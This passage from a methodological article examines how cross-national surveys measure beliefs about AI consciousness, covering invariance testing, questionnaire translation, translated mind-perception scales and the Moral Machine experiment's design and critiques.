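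Bratt then used the 23 countries that took part in all three rounds to check whether an alignment analysis would have detected this. The figures are the percentages of loadings and intercepts that the analysis flagged as differing between countries.

| Type of trust | Round before | Round with mixed methods | Round after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in other people | 7.6% | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| Trust in politics | 27.1% | 18.3% | 23.0% |

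The round with the known fault did best of the three on this measure. Removing the interviewer presumably lowered the answers to all the trust questions together, and any shift the questions share is modeled as a change in trust.

### What the tests cannot detect

These tests cannot be run on a single question. B's average of 2.7 on "is conscious" could come from an intercept of 1.9 and an average belief of 1.0, or from an intercept of 1.2 and an average belief of 1.875. Both fit perfectly, as do infinitely many other combinations. Multinational polls that ask just one question about AI consciousness therefore cannot show whether the countries differ in belief or in vocabulary, even if their samples are excellent.

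Three items are only slightly better. They supply three variances and three covariances, and a model with one latent variable also has six unknowns, three loadings and three error variances. The model therefore nearly always reproduces the data exactly, whether or not the items are related. The later steps can still fail, because making the loadings or intercepts equal across countries leaves fewer unknowns than observed quantities. Bratt got round the problem by analysing two three-item measures together. Six items give 21 variances and covariances against 13 unknowns, so the model can fail to fit.

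When Bratt put both kinds of trust in one model, alignment flagged between about 30% and 66% of the loadings and intercepts, depending on the round, but it always flagged less than 20% when trust in other people had its own model. Some items failed repeatedly, such as the French version of a question about whether people try to be fair. A failure that recurs in new samples is good evidence of a real difference in wording or culture. Many other failures appeared in some rounds but not others.

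Passing these tests also doesn't show what a scale measures. A questionnaire that asks whether AI thinks, understands, plans and is conscious might have the same loadings and intercepts in twenty countries because people everywhere take all four items to be about intelligence. The researcher would then have a sound comparison of perceived intelligence, but would have mislabeled it. This is a realistic worry because "consciousness" was associated about equally with the capacity to feel and the capacity to act in Gray and colleagues' study. When researchers run these tests on translated scales for attributing minds to machines, the content of the items matters as much as the fit.

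A failed test can also be informative. If people in one country are unusually reluctant to call AI conscious, given how much feeling they attribute to it, the translated word for "conscious" may have a narrower meaning. They may also think consciousness requires belonging to a community, as some of the African participants in Hall's study did. Allowing the item's intercept to differ between countries corrects for both in the same way, and in the second case it discards an interesting finding.

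### Anchoring vignettes

Even with a single question, researchers can learn something about how people use an answer scale by also having them rate a fixed example. Gary King and colleagues introduced these examples, called anchoring vignettes, in 2004. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, and the Chinese respondents rated themselves higher. The respondents also used the same scale to rate several fictional people, each described in a sentence or two. When King and colleagues compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the fictional people, Mexico ranked higher.

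For AI, the vignette might describe a household robot that cries out when someone drops it and then avoids that person. Suppose a respondent in country A rates ChatGPT's consciousness 2 out of 5 and the robot's 3, while a respondent in country B rates them 3 and 4. The raw answers differ, but both people place ChatGPT below the robot. The researcher replaces each rating of ChatGPT with its position below, level with or above the rating of the robot. One vignette gives three possible positions, and each additional vignette adds two.

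The method assumes that people rate the vignette and the real target by the same standard. It also assumes that people in every country see the vignette as describing the same amount of whatever the scale measures. The second assumption is reasonable for many questions about health, since someone who can't climb a flight of stairs has much the same difficulty in any country. It is much less reasonable for machine consciousness, because people disagree about whether a robot that cries out is conscious. If everyone in B is more inclined to see machines as conscious, they will rate both the robot and ChatGPT higher, and the correction will remove a real difference in belief as if it were a difference in response style.

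Humans and objects might be safer anchors. Nearly everyone should agree that a healthy adult who is awake is conscious and that a stone isn't. Ladak and colleagues did something somewhat similar in a survey of Americans that included animals and objects. But these anchors are mostly useful near the ends of the scale. Animals would anchor the middle, and Neldner and colleagues found that communities disagree about those too.

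### Is invariance necessary at all?

Some researchers think that invariance testing has become too strict. The political scientist Christian Welzel has argued for years that indices can be useful without passing these tests. Maksim Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, answered no, after trying to test an index of values that Welzel uses and finding too much non-invariance for the models to work. In a response that Rudnev published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel objected that scholars throw out measures for lacking internal coherence even when they are strongly linked to what they ought to predict.

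Welzel and colleagues set out the full case in 2021, including an argument about what an index is. The standard equation treats answers as effects of a hidden belief, so the items should rise and fall together. But a researcher can also define a quantity as the sum of its parts. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, which is the total of what someone drinks, whether or not people who drink more beer also drink more wine. An index of how many legal protections people would give to AI could work the same way.

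Items that add up to a total still have to mean the same thing in every country. A survey that counted glasses of beer would give misleading comparisons if glasses were twice as big in one country. And belief in AI sentience looks more like a hidden cause of people's answers to several questions than a total of those answers.

Welzel and colleagues also argue that tests often fail for purely arithmetic reasons. *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023) restates the argument that, on scales with a fixed top and bottom, countries with very different averages will appear non-invariant for that reason alone. This may well happen with beliefs about AI. If most people in one country give AI the lowest possible rating for pain, those who are fairly doubtful that AI can feel pain and those who are certain it can't will give the same answer. The item's loading will then be lower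 there than in a country where people use the whole scale, even if the translation is perfect. A failed test therefore doesn't always mean a bad translation. The raw averages are still unreliable, though, because the bottom of the scale also shrinks real differences between countries.

Averaging thousands of answers cancels out random errors, so country scores can be sound even if individual scores aren't. But averaging doesn't remove the 0.7 points in the example, because they come from the meaning of a word rather than from random error.

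In 2022 Meuleman and colleagues replied in defence of the tests, arguing that non-invariance can distort averages, rankings and associations in ways that are hard to tell from real differences. Fischer, Karl and colleagues were more conciliatory in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*. They agreed that factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but argued that a measure can correlate with what theory predicts and still be biased. For example, suppose a theory predicts stronger belief in AI sentience in poorer countries. If people there tend to agree more with survey statements of any kind, this acquiescence alone would seem to confirm the theory.

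Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) reject the requirement on more general grounds. According to Bratt, they hold that invariance testing can't replace the non-statistical work of showing that a measure means the same thing in each group, though they still find the tests useful for understanding data. Partial invariance shows why someone might distrust the statistical remedies. If one item fails in Germany and another in Austria, a comparison of Poland with Germany uses different questions from a comparison of Poland with Austria. Researchers who drop every item that fails may also be left with a scale that no one would have designed.

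Bratt compared simple country averages with scores corrected by alignment, using answers from 546,954 people in 39 European countries. The two correlated at .98 or higher for both kinds of trust. Within single countries over time, the correlation was usually as high, but for political trust in Belgium it was only .79. Bratt concludes that simple averages are often good enough for describing countries, provided that researchers check them against a more careful method. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because two methods can agree when both miss the same problem, and alignment did not detect the effect of removing the interviewers.

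The same argument has since appeared in psychology. Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, trace the demand for invariance to worries about fairness in high-stakes testing of individuals and propose another way to validate measures across groups. Sterner and Goretzko (2026), in *The mismeasure of comparability*, agree that invariance shouldn't be a precondition for comparing groups, but doubt that correlations between country scores and outside indices are an adequate substitute.

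That alternative is especially weak for beliefs about AI sentience. Researchers can check a measure of political trust by seeing whether scores are lower in countries with more corruption. There is no established theory of which countries should believe most strongly in machine consciousness, so there is no obvious outside index to check the scores against. Averaging also does not remove the known problems with the words. Demanding full scalar invariance would rule out nearly every comparison of many countries, but researchers who compare averages should at least ask several questions and show whether the result depends on one of them.

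Researchers can also ask people what they took the questions to mean. Leitgöb and colleagues recommend interviews before the survey and "web probing", in which an online questionnaire follows an item with an open question about the answer. In the example, if a few dozen people in B said they had called AI conscious because "it always responds", researchers would learn more about the 0.7-point gap than they could from any fit index.

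## Translated scales for attributing minds to machines

Statistical tests can reveal a bad translation only after people have answered the questionnaire, so survey researchers also try to prevent bad translations beforehand. Behr, Braun and Dorer (2016) say in *Measurement Instruments in Cross-National Surveys* that comparable questionnaires need both. Researchers who translate scales about the minds of machines have usually done some statistical testing but little to prevent bad translations. The translated scales with the best test results measure how empathetic a machine seems rather than whether people think it has feelings.

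### How a questionnaire gets into another language

In the simplest procedure, called forward translation, one translator turns the English questionnaire into another language, such as German. Back-translation, which the psychologist Richard Brislin described in 1970, adds a check. A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the German back into English, and the researchers compare the two English texts. The method probably appeals to researchers partly because they don't need to know German to make the comparison.

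Back translation sometimes catches mistakes. Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give an example in which a German translator rendered "campaigning", as something charities do, as *Wahlkampf*, which only refers to elections. Comparing the original with the back translation, "election campaigning", exposed the mistake.

But a bad translation can also pass back-translation. Another English item was "I have felt downhearted and depressed". The German version used *depressiv*, which suggests the illness more than a low mood, and the back-translator wrote "I've felt low and depressed". The English word "depressed" covers both the illness and the mood, so the change in meaning did not show in the back-translation, and anyone comparing the two English sentences would conclude that the German was fine.

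Back-translation also produces false alarms. "A club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation", which looks wrong although the translation was sound. Behr's *Assessing the use of back translation* examined how well the method had worked in the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When additional people repeated the comparison of the original and back-translated English texts, they did not flag the same faults as the official checkers. Native speakers who read the translations themselves found many problems that back-translation had missed.

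Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in *Translation*, no longer recommend back-translation. They recommend a team procedure called TRAPD, which stands for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation:

1. Two translators work independently and note anything that gave them trouble.
2. A reviewer goes through both versions with the translators.
3. An adjudicator settles what remains open and approves a version for testing.
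4. The team tries the questionnaire out on people like the intended respondents.
5. Everyone records the decisions and the reasons for them.

If one French translator writes *sensible* and the other *doué de sentience*, the team has to discuss the difference before any respondent sees the question. Talking aloud also helps the team catch words that people write but rarely say. Records of the discussion can later help explain why an item produced unusual answers in one country. Answer options need the same care as questions. Mohler and colleagues describe how inconsistent translations of the option "fair" produced different patterns of answers in health surveys in four countries.

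TRAPD has less direct evidence behind it than its reputation suggests. Behr and Hanke said in 2019 that data comparing the methods were lacking, and they were planning their own experiment. They cite an earlier experiment by Epstein and colleagues (2015), who found that an expert committee improved the translation of a health questionnaire and that back-translation did not. Otherwise, the case for team translation rests mostly on known problems with back-translation.

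Researchers often pretest questions with cognitive interviews, in which a few people answer the questions and explain how they understood them. The Washington Group's *Translation Guidelines*, written for surveys on disability, treat this as a vital step. *Translation of established public health measurement instruments into Arabic and Dari*, from the German social science institute GESIS, reports what people took "troubles" to mean in a translated health question. Four described reactions to bad external events, and four said that troubles could be physical as well as psychological. People with these different readings could give different answers even if they were equally healthy.

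Interviewers can also ask people what a word means to them. The translation company RWS (2024) asked patients in 18 languages what "depressed" meant to them and whether it was the same as being sad. A team translating a scale about AI could ask, "What does 'aware' mean to you here?" and "Could something be aware without feeling anything?" Web probes, which put such questions in an online survey, can reach hundreds of people, but no interviewer is there to follow up on a vague answer.

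### The Italian Awareness Attribution Scale

The Awareness Attribution Scale has 14 statements about an entity, including "can have intense experiences", "knows that it has its own identity" and "can know where it is". Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 5. Sarda Gou, Marchesi and colleagues (2026) translated the scale into Italian in *The Awareness Attribution Scale*.

The team began with a machine translation. Two native Italian speakers, only one of whom knew what the scale was meant to measure, reviewed the draft separately, and the team merged their comments. A bilingual translator who had not seen the original then translated the merged version back into English. This exposed a fault in the Italian version of "can understand why it has its own identity". The draft used *perché*, which means both "why" and "because", and the item came back as "can understand because it has its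 own identity". The team replaced *perché* with *per quale motivo* ("for what reason"). Experts then discussed every item.

The team cites a guideline by Beaton and colleagues that calls for at least two independent forward translations, according to a summary by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2010). Two people correcting the same machine draft are less likely than two independent translators to notice that a quite different wording was possible. The team reports no interviews about how Italians understood the items. It tested the translation by surveying 200 native speakers, recruited through Prolific, who rated four entities.

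| Entity | Average rating (1–5) | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1.16 | .86 |
| Humanoid robot | 2.68 | .89 |
| Dog | 3.77 | .87 |
| Human | 4.90 | .78 |

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of items. With *k* items, it is:

alpha = *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Alpha is high when people who score above average on one item tend to do so on the others. It can't show whether two language versions of a scale are comparable. Suppose the Italian wording of one item makes everyone's answer 0.7 points higher. This doesn't change the variance of the answers, so alpha stays the same and doesn't reveal the false difference between countries.

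The order of the entities (human, dog, robot, rock) matched the English study. This suggests that Italians understood the items broadly as intended, but it's an easy test to pass. The ratings of the robot and the dog are more than a point apart, so a translation error that shifted ratings by 0.3 points would not change the order, but it could still invalidate a comparison of how Italians and English speakers rate robots.

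Sarda Gou and colleagues did not report a test of measurement invariance, though they conclude that their results provide evidence for it across languages and cultures. High alphas and a familiar ranking are compatible with invariance, but also with the kind of mistranslation that an invariance test is meant to detect.

The robot's average of 2.68 is also hard to interpret as a belief about sentience because it combines answers about different mental capacities. Someone could agree that a robot can know where it is and plan actions, which delivery robots arguably do, while denying that it has intense experiences.

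### Two scales that researchers did test

The TOROS scale is a useful comparison because it measures transparency, which is less contested than awareness. Transparency here means how well people understand what a robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) describes how the scale was developed with 1,223 participants. The first 322 answered 64 draft items in English, which the team cut to 26. Two independent translators then produced German and Italian versions by forward and back translation. The other 901 participants, about 300 per language, watched a video of the robot Pepper behaving transparently or opaquely and rated it.

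The scale reached metric invariance but not scalar invariance, so researchers can compare associations across the three languages but not average scores. The published table gives a CFI of .906 for both the metric and scalar steps, which seems to be an error. The chi-square figures in the same table imply a CFI of about .893 for the scalar step, which would be a fall of .013, slightly more than the usual limit of .01. The German version also had the worst fit when each language version was tested separately.

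Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the averages anyway and found that German speakers rated the robot as more transparent than English speakers did. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, so small that a few oddly worded items could have caused it. The evidence for an effect of the robot's behaviour is much stronger. Transparent behaviour raised ratings by about two standard deviations, and differences in wording can't explain this because the researchers assigned the videos at random in every language.

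*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the translation of the scale's ten items into Chinese. Two human translators and several AI systems produced the first drafts. Four bilingual experts then wrote their own versions and spent about 75 minutes discussing the items one by one.

"The system seemed emotionally intelligent" was the hardest item to translate. Back-translation showed that the panel's first wording meant intelligence expressed through emotion, and a second panel corrected it. For "The system sympathized with me", the usual Chinese word, *tóngqíng*, often implies pity, so the experts chose *gòngqíng*, which is closer to "empathised". The Chinese item probably suits an empathy scale better than the English one does, but the two no longer mean quite the same thing.

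The researchers showed 200 people in mainland China videos of four systems and compared their ratings with those of an existing English-language sample of 200. The comparative fit index (CFI) fell from .974 to .971 when they held the loadings equal across the two samples, and to .964 when they held the intercepts equal too, so the scale met the criteria for configural, metric and scalar invariance. They say that an earlier German version also met them.

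Even so, the scores are hard to compare. The two groups gave similar ratings to a friendly robot and a friendly voice assistant, but the Chinese group rated two plain apps as far more empathetic. On the subscale for emotional responsiveness, the medians differed by as much as 52 points out of 100. Schmidmaier and colleagues argue that a general translation fault would have shifted the ratings of all four systems, and offer three other explanations:

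- Chinese respondents may avoid the "strongly disagree" end of a scale, which would mostly affect systems that deserve low ratings.
- The samples came from different companies, Prolific and dataSpring.
- People in China may interpret a lack of empathetic behaviour differently.

The first explanation has some support from earlier studies, though 52 points seems a lot for a response style alone to explain. The comparison has other weaknesses. The team had to give the videos new Mandarin voices, so the groups did not watch quite the same thing. Also, 167 of the 200 people in the "English" sample lived in the European Economic Area, which doesn't include Britain, so many were probably answering in a second language. The scale passed a test for scalar invariance, but that does not show what the largest difference in the study means.

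The scale also does not measure whether people believe a system is sentient. A person can agree with items such as "The system expressed emotions" and "The system showed interest in me" while being certain that the system feels nothing.

### Cultural differences found without a test

In *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022) make the more radical claim that a question about a robot's mind means different things in different cultures. Their first experiment had 270 participants in 27 countries. Fifteen of those countries supplied three people or fewer, so the results describe a mixed sample, not individual countries. The second experiment had 313 participants: 99 from Korea, 54 from Japan, 81 from Germany and 79 from the United States.

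Participants saw 13 scenes with a humanoid robot called iCub. For each scene, they rated the fit of a mental description ("iCub is interested in these objects") and a mechanical one ("iCub is scanning the environment"). The researchers called the difference between the two ratings mentalization. To measure humanization, they had participants move a slider between the outlines of a robot and a human. Participants also said how far they thought the robot had a spirit or was conscious. Separate questionnaires covered animism (the belief that spirits exist in all things) and whether the robot had intentions, thoughts and emotions.

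In the second experiment, Westerners with stronger animist beliefs tended to place the robot closer to humans, while East Asians with stronger animist beliefs tended to prefer mental descriptions of it. The model explained 12.9% of the variation in humanization among Westerners but 0.2% among East Asians. For mentalization, it explained 3.5% among Westerners and 11.9% among East Asians. Spatola and colleagues infer that Westerners understand "Does this robot have a mind?" as closer to "How human is this robot?", while East Asians understand it as closer to "Can this robot think and have emotions?"

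If they are right, adding up yes answers from Germany and Japan would combine answers to two different questions. But the evidence is indirect. The finding is about associations, so it depends on the measures having equal loadings in both regions, and the researchers report neither an invariance test nor a translation procedure. They fitted a separate model to each region and don't report directly testing whether the links differ. They also acknowledge that "spirit" and "mind" may mean different things in different cultures. If Korean or Japanese respondents understand "spirit" as something close to "mind", their answers about the two will be more strongly related, whatever they believe about robots. A few dozen cognitive interviews in each country would test the claim about meaning much more directly.

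Spatola and colleagues also doubt that ratings from the Godspeed questionnaire, a well-known set of scales for judging robots, can be compared between cultures. Respondents rate a robot on scales between two contrasting words, such as "artificial" and "lifelike", so each item depends on how both words are translated and on how people see the contrast between them. Researchers have nonetheless translated the questionnaire into languages including Japanese, Arabic, Greek and Chinese.

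In *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016) asked 500 Japanese respondents to rate seven targets, including a baby, a tree, a communication robot and a supercomputer, on Gray and colleagues' standard list of 18 mental capacities. They report the same two dimensions as Gray and colleagues, experience and agency. They also found that robots and supercomputers scored higher on agency than adult humans did, and suggest that Japanese people may attribute more agency to machines than Westerners do.

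Their table of loadings suggests that the result is an artifact of the factor analysis. The researchers seem not to have rotated the factors. All 18 capacities load strongly on the "experience" factor, including planning (.65), so it looks more like a general measure of how much mind something has. On the "agency" factor, planning loads .59 but hunger loads −.57, so rating humans as more capable of hunger than robots lowers humans' agency scores relative to robots'. The result therefore doesn't show that Japanese respondents thought robots were better at planning than people.

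The format also differed. Most of Gray and colleagues' respondents compared two characters at a time, while the Japanese respondents rated each target separately. Takahashi and colleagues did not test measurement invariance, and so many differences between the studies would have made the results of a test hard to interpret.

### What has never been tested

Researchers do not agree on what a scale of this kind should contain, even in English. A critical review published in 2024 examined 501 papers for questionnaires that measure whether people attribute mental states to humanoid robots, and only 11 qualified. The questionnaires usually treated mental states as one part of a general tendency to see things as human. The reviewers found no agreed definition or set of dimensions.

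Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, found three dimensions in several American samples, and sometimes five. He left "consciousness" out of his list because it had not clearly belonged to either of the two dimensions in Gray and colleagues' data. Tzelios and colleagues (2022) argue for a single dimension. The HRI Scale Database's *Unidimensional Mind Perception* (2025) gives their measure a score of 62% against guidelines for scale development. A translator who uses one of these scales also adopts its theory of how the mind is divided, which may be wrong even for Americans.

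The scales may also fail to separate beliefs about sentience from beliefs about autonomy. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that, in one experiment, scores on an established mind-perception measure correlated .89 with perceived sentience and .82 with perceived autonomy. The experiment prompted people to think of an AI as sentient or not sentient, which probably strengthened the correlations. Still, a researcher who translated only the general measure would struggle to tell whether two countries differed in how much sentience or how much autonomy people attributed to AI.

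The table gives the highest level of invariance reported for each translated measure. It includes a German version of the Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale, an anthropomorphism questionnaire that Spatola helped develop. *German Translation of the Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale* (Kühnlenz and Kühnlenz, 2025) gives estimates of its reliability from earlier studies.

| Measure | What people judge | Languages or regions | Level reached |
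|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale | how empathetic a system seems | English and Chinese; English and German | scalar |
| TOROS | how understandable a robot is | English, German, Italian | metric |
| Awareness Attribution Scale | awareness | English, Italian | no test reported |
| Gray and colleagues' 18 capacities, as used by Takahashi and colleagues | experience and agency | English, Japanese | no test reported |
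| Measures used by Spatola and colleagues | mind, spirit and likeness to humans | Western and East Asian samples | no test reported |
| Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale | human-like qualities | English, German | no test reported |

None of the measures that deal directly with a machine's mind or awareness has a reported test. This is common in other fields too. Schmidmaier and colleagues cite Klotz and colleagues, who reviewed more than 300 studies and found that most researchers relied on back-translation, few reported systematic pretests, and even fewer gave statistical evidence that the versions were equivalent.

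Cost is not a good reason to skip a first test. Schmidmaier and colleagues recruited 200 Chinese respondents at €1.60 each and reused an English sample that anyone can download. Sarda Gou and colleagues already had ratings from 200 Italians, who rated the same four entities on the same 14 items as in the English study.

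## The Moral Machine experiment as a model for global surveys

The translated scales all depend on words for what a machine thinks or feels. Researchers can avoid many of those words by asking people to choose between two outcomes. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided who should die when a self-driving car could not save everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The site reached far more people and countries than any survey about machine consciousness, although its choices did not concern that subject.

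### How the dilemmas worked

Each dilemma involved a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. One picture showed what would happen if the car stayed on course, and another showed what would happen if it swerved. Either way, the car would kill one to five characters. The 20 possible characters included a baby in a stroller, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture.

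A session consisted of 13 dilemmas in random order. Twelve covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: young or old, male or female, fit or less fit, high or low social status, humans or pets, and more or fewer characters. The remaining one was completely random. The software also randomly varied which group the car would hit if it did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas.

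Awad and colleagues measured the influence of each feature with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, it is:

AMCE = (share of young groups spared) − (share of elderly groups spared), averaged over all the other features

Suppose visitors answer 800 dilemmas about age. In half of them the young group is in the car's path, and in the other half the elderly group is.

| Group in the car's path | Dilemmas | Visitors spare the young | Visitors spare the elderly |
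|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 400 | 280 | 120 |
| Elderly | 400 | 320 | 80 |

Visitors spare the young in 600 of the 800 dilemmas (.75) and the elderly in 200 (.25), so the AMCE for youth is .50. In the same dilemmas, the car stays on course in 120 + 320 = 440 (.55) and swerves in 360 (.45), so the AMCE for inaction is .10. Because the software decides at random who is in the car's path, a general reluctance to swerve helps the young and the elderly equally often and cancels out of the age effect.

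This works only if the conditions are balanced. If the young were in the car's path in 600 dilemmas and the elderly in 200, the same habits would produce an AMCE of .45. Some conditions on the real site were more common than others, so Awad and colleagues gave the rarer ones more weight.

The size of an AMCE also depends on which groups researchers pair. The experiment's AMCE for age was .49. Every dilemma about age paired a younger group with an older one, so visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. If half of the dilemmas had instead paired groups of the same age, the AMCE would have been about .245, even with no change in anyone's opinions. Researchers therefore can't directly compare AMCEs from surveys with different pairing rules.

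### What visitors chose

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred to spare people crossing legally. Their preference for letting the car stay on course was weak, at .06. When one side was a single character, visitors spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult, and spared a criminal less often than a dog.

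Awad and colleagues then calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 visitors. They put the nine on a common scale and had a computer repeatedly merge the most similar countries and groups of countries. This produced three large clusters:

- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern cluster, with Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others;
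- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories with French ties.

The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Visitors in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and fit people.

The clusters can make countries look more different than they are because the common scale magnifies small differences. The AMCE for sparing more characters ran from about .4 to .6 across the 130 countries. Even at the bottom of that range, visitors chose the larger group about 70% of the time.

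Differences between countries also correlated with other national statistics. Visitors from more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more characters (a correlation of .50 across 87 countries) and for saving the young (.43). Those from countries with a stronger rule of law were less forgiving of people who crossed illegally (.30). The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its visitors' choices differed from those of Americans (.49).

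Awad and colleagues took these patterns as a sign that the data were sound even though visitors chose to take part. Noise would be unlikely to produce such patterns, but a biased sample could. For example, visitors from more unequal countries more strongly preferred saving executives over homeless people. This may be because people who live with inequality come to accept it. But Awad and colleagues also suggest that high-status people may have been especially overrepresented among visitors from unequal countries, in which case part of the correlation reflects who visited the site.

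### Who visited, and what reweighting could repair

People found the Moral Machine through news coverage and through friends who shared their results. Most of those who answered an optional demographic survey were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and 27% were women. Nobody knows how closely these respondents resembled the visitors who skipped the survey.

The experiment collected so many decisions that random error was tiny. The standard error of the age effect was .0008, so chance alone would rarely move the estimate by more than .002. The unrepresentative sample was a bigger concern.

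Awad and colleagues tested how much this mattered in the United States by reweighting the answers (post-stratification). They divided American respondents into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and compared each cell's share of the sample with its share of the population in census data. For instance, if older women on low incomes made up 0.5% of the sample but 5% of the population, each of their answers would count ten times. Twenty cells, covering less than 4% of the population, had no respondents. Reweighting noticeably changed the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers but hardly changed the strongest preferences.

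This is good evidence that the surplus of young men did not create the main American results. But weighting can't correct for differences between visitors and non-visitors in the same cell. Suppose half of the older women in a country are curious about self-driving cars, and that 80% of the curious and 40% of the others would spare the young. The true figure for older women is 60%. If only the curious ones visit the site, it records 80%, and counting each of their answers ten times doesn't change that.

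Awad and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they did not repeat the exercise for the other 129 countries. They suggest that their sample may resemble the people most likely to buy self-driving cars early. That group is reasonable to ask about sales but less suitable for deciding whom cars should spare, since pedestrians who will never own one are also at risk.

A worldwide average depends on how much weight each country gets. The published averages give the most weight to the countries with the most visitors, such as the United States, Russia and Germany. Researchers could instead weight every country equally, which would give Luxembourg as much weight as India, or weight countries by population, which would let a few large ones dominate. Awad and colleagues consider all three options defensible but open to criticism.

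### Pictures instead of words

Visitors could complete a dilemma without reading a description of it. A button opened a text version, which bilingual translators had prepared by forward and back translation. If differences in wording had created the clusters of countries, the clusters should have disappeared among people who never opened the text. Awad and colleagues analysed only those people's answers and found nearly the same clusters, with a few changes among countries with French ties.

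Pictures also need interpretation. A skull stands for death, and visitors had to recognise a small figure as an executive or a homeless person. Effects were larger when people had read the description, which suggests that some people who hadn't read it misread the pictures or missed details. An icon for a doctor may be easier to recognise in one country than in another. The check on language can't detect this, because everyone saw the same icons.

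The question also still contained the word "should", and the site had to explain the task in words. The site was only in English for about its first five months, and it never had a Hindi, Bengali or Swahili version. People who read none of the site's ten languages were unlikely to take part, and in many countries those who read one are more educated than average.

### When people can choose equal treatment

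Moral Machine visitors could not say that the car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected the results. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, and asked separate questions about general rules instead of showing complicated crashes. Some respondents had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. Others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

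Of those who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. In another study, 89.9% of Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, over one that also considered personal traits.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published a reply alongside the criticism. They pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing but the third did not. Someone could describe the same policy as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this and run a version in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender.

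Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the original site. After a session, visitors could set nine sliders to show how much each feature ought to matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 people, the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding remained strong. The most common setting for gender, fitness and social status was equal treatment, even though visitors had favoured executives over the homeless in the dilemmas.

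The slider results support Bigman and Gray on gender, fitness and status, but not on age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents had chosen equality. The slider result for age isn't decisive either, because each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the final answer towards those choices. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who had moved the slider, but those people had also seen its starting position. Most people probably want cars to ignore gender and status, but whether they want cars to favour children seems to depend on how researchers ask.

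### From preferences to policy

Philosophers have objected to using such results to guide policy at all, partly because a preference may be a prejudice. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the site made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The combined choices might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to program cars to discriminate by race.

An average can also hide what most people think. If 40% of visitors always spare the fitter group and the other 60% spare it in only two dilemmas out of five, the fitter group survives in 64% of dilemmas, for an AMCE of .28, even though most visitors lean against it. The average also leaves out people's reasons. Some visitors may have spared children because children have more years to live, and others because they felt protective, and a policymaker might accept only one of those reasons.

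Awad and colleagues mostly make a more modest claim, that policymakers need not follow public opinion but should know about it, because people may refuse to buy cars whose rules they dislike. They discuss a German ethics commission that ruled out any distinction by age, and warn that a government with such a rule would have to explain it after a car killed a child. The survey is relevant to this argument, which is about what the public will accept. Elsewhere they go further and hope for machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences". Justifying that hope would require an argument that the preferences are right. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a compromise that some researchers favour, a "hybrid" method that combines lay people's intuitions with expert judgment.

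The dilemmas were also unrealistic because visitors knew exactly who would die. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, instead asked nearly 11,000 people in eight countries how a self-driving car should position itself in its lane during everyday driving to divide risk among road users. The answers were very similar across countries. Differences between countries on crash dilemmas may therefore be a poor guide to how much they would disagree about ordinary driving rules.

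### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

Another part of the website asked about the trolley problem instead of self-driving cars. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to three versions of the problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the first version, a man can switch the trolley to a side track, where it kills one person. In the second, the side track loops back, so the trolley would still kill the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. In the third, the man has to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

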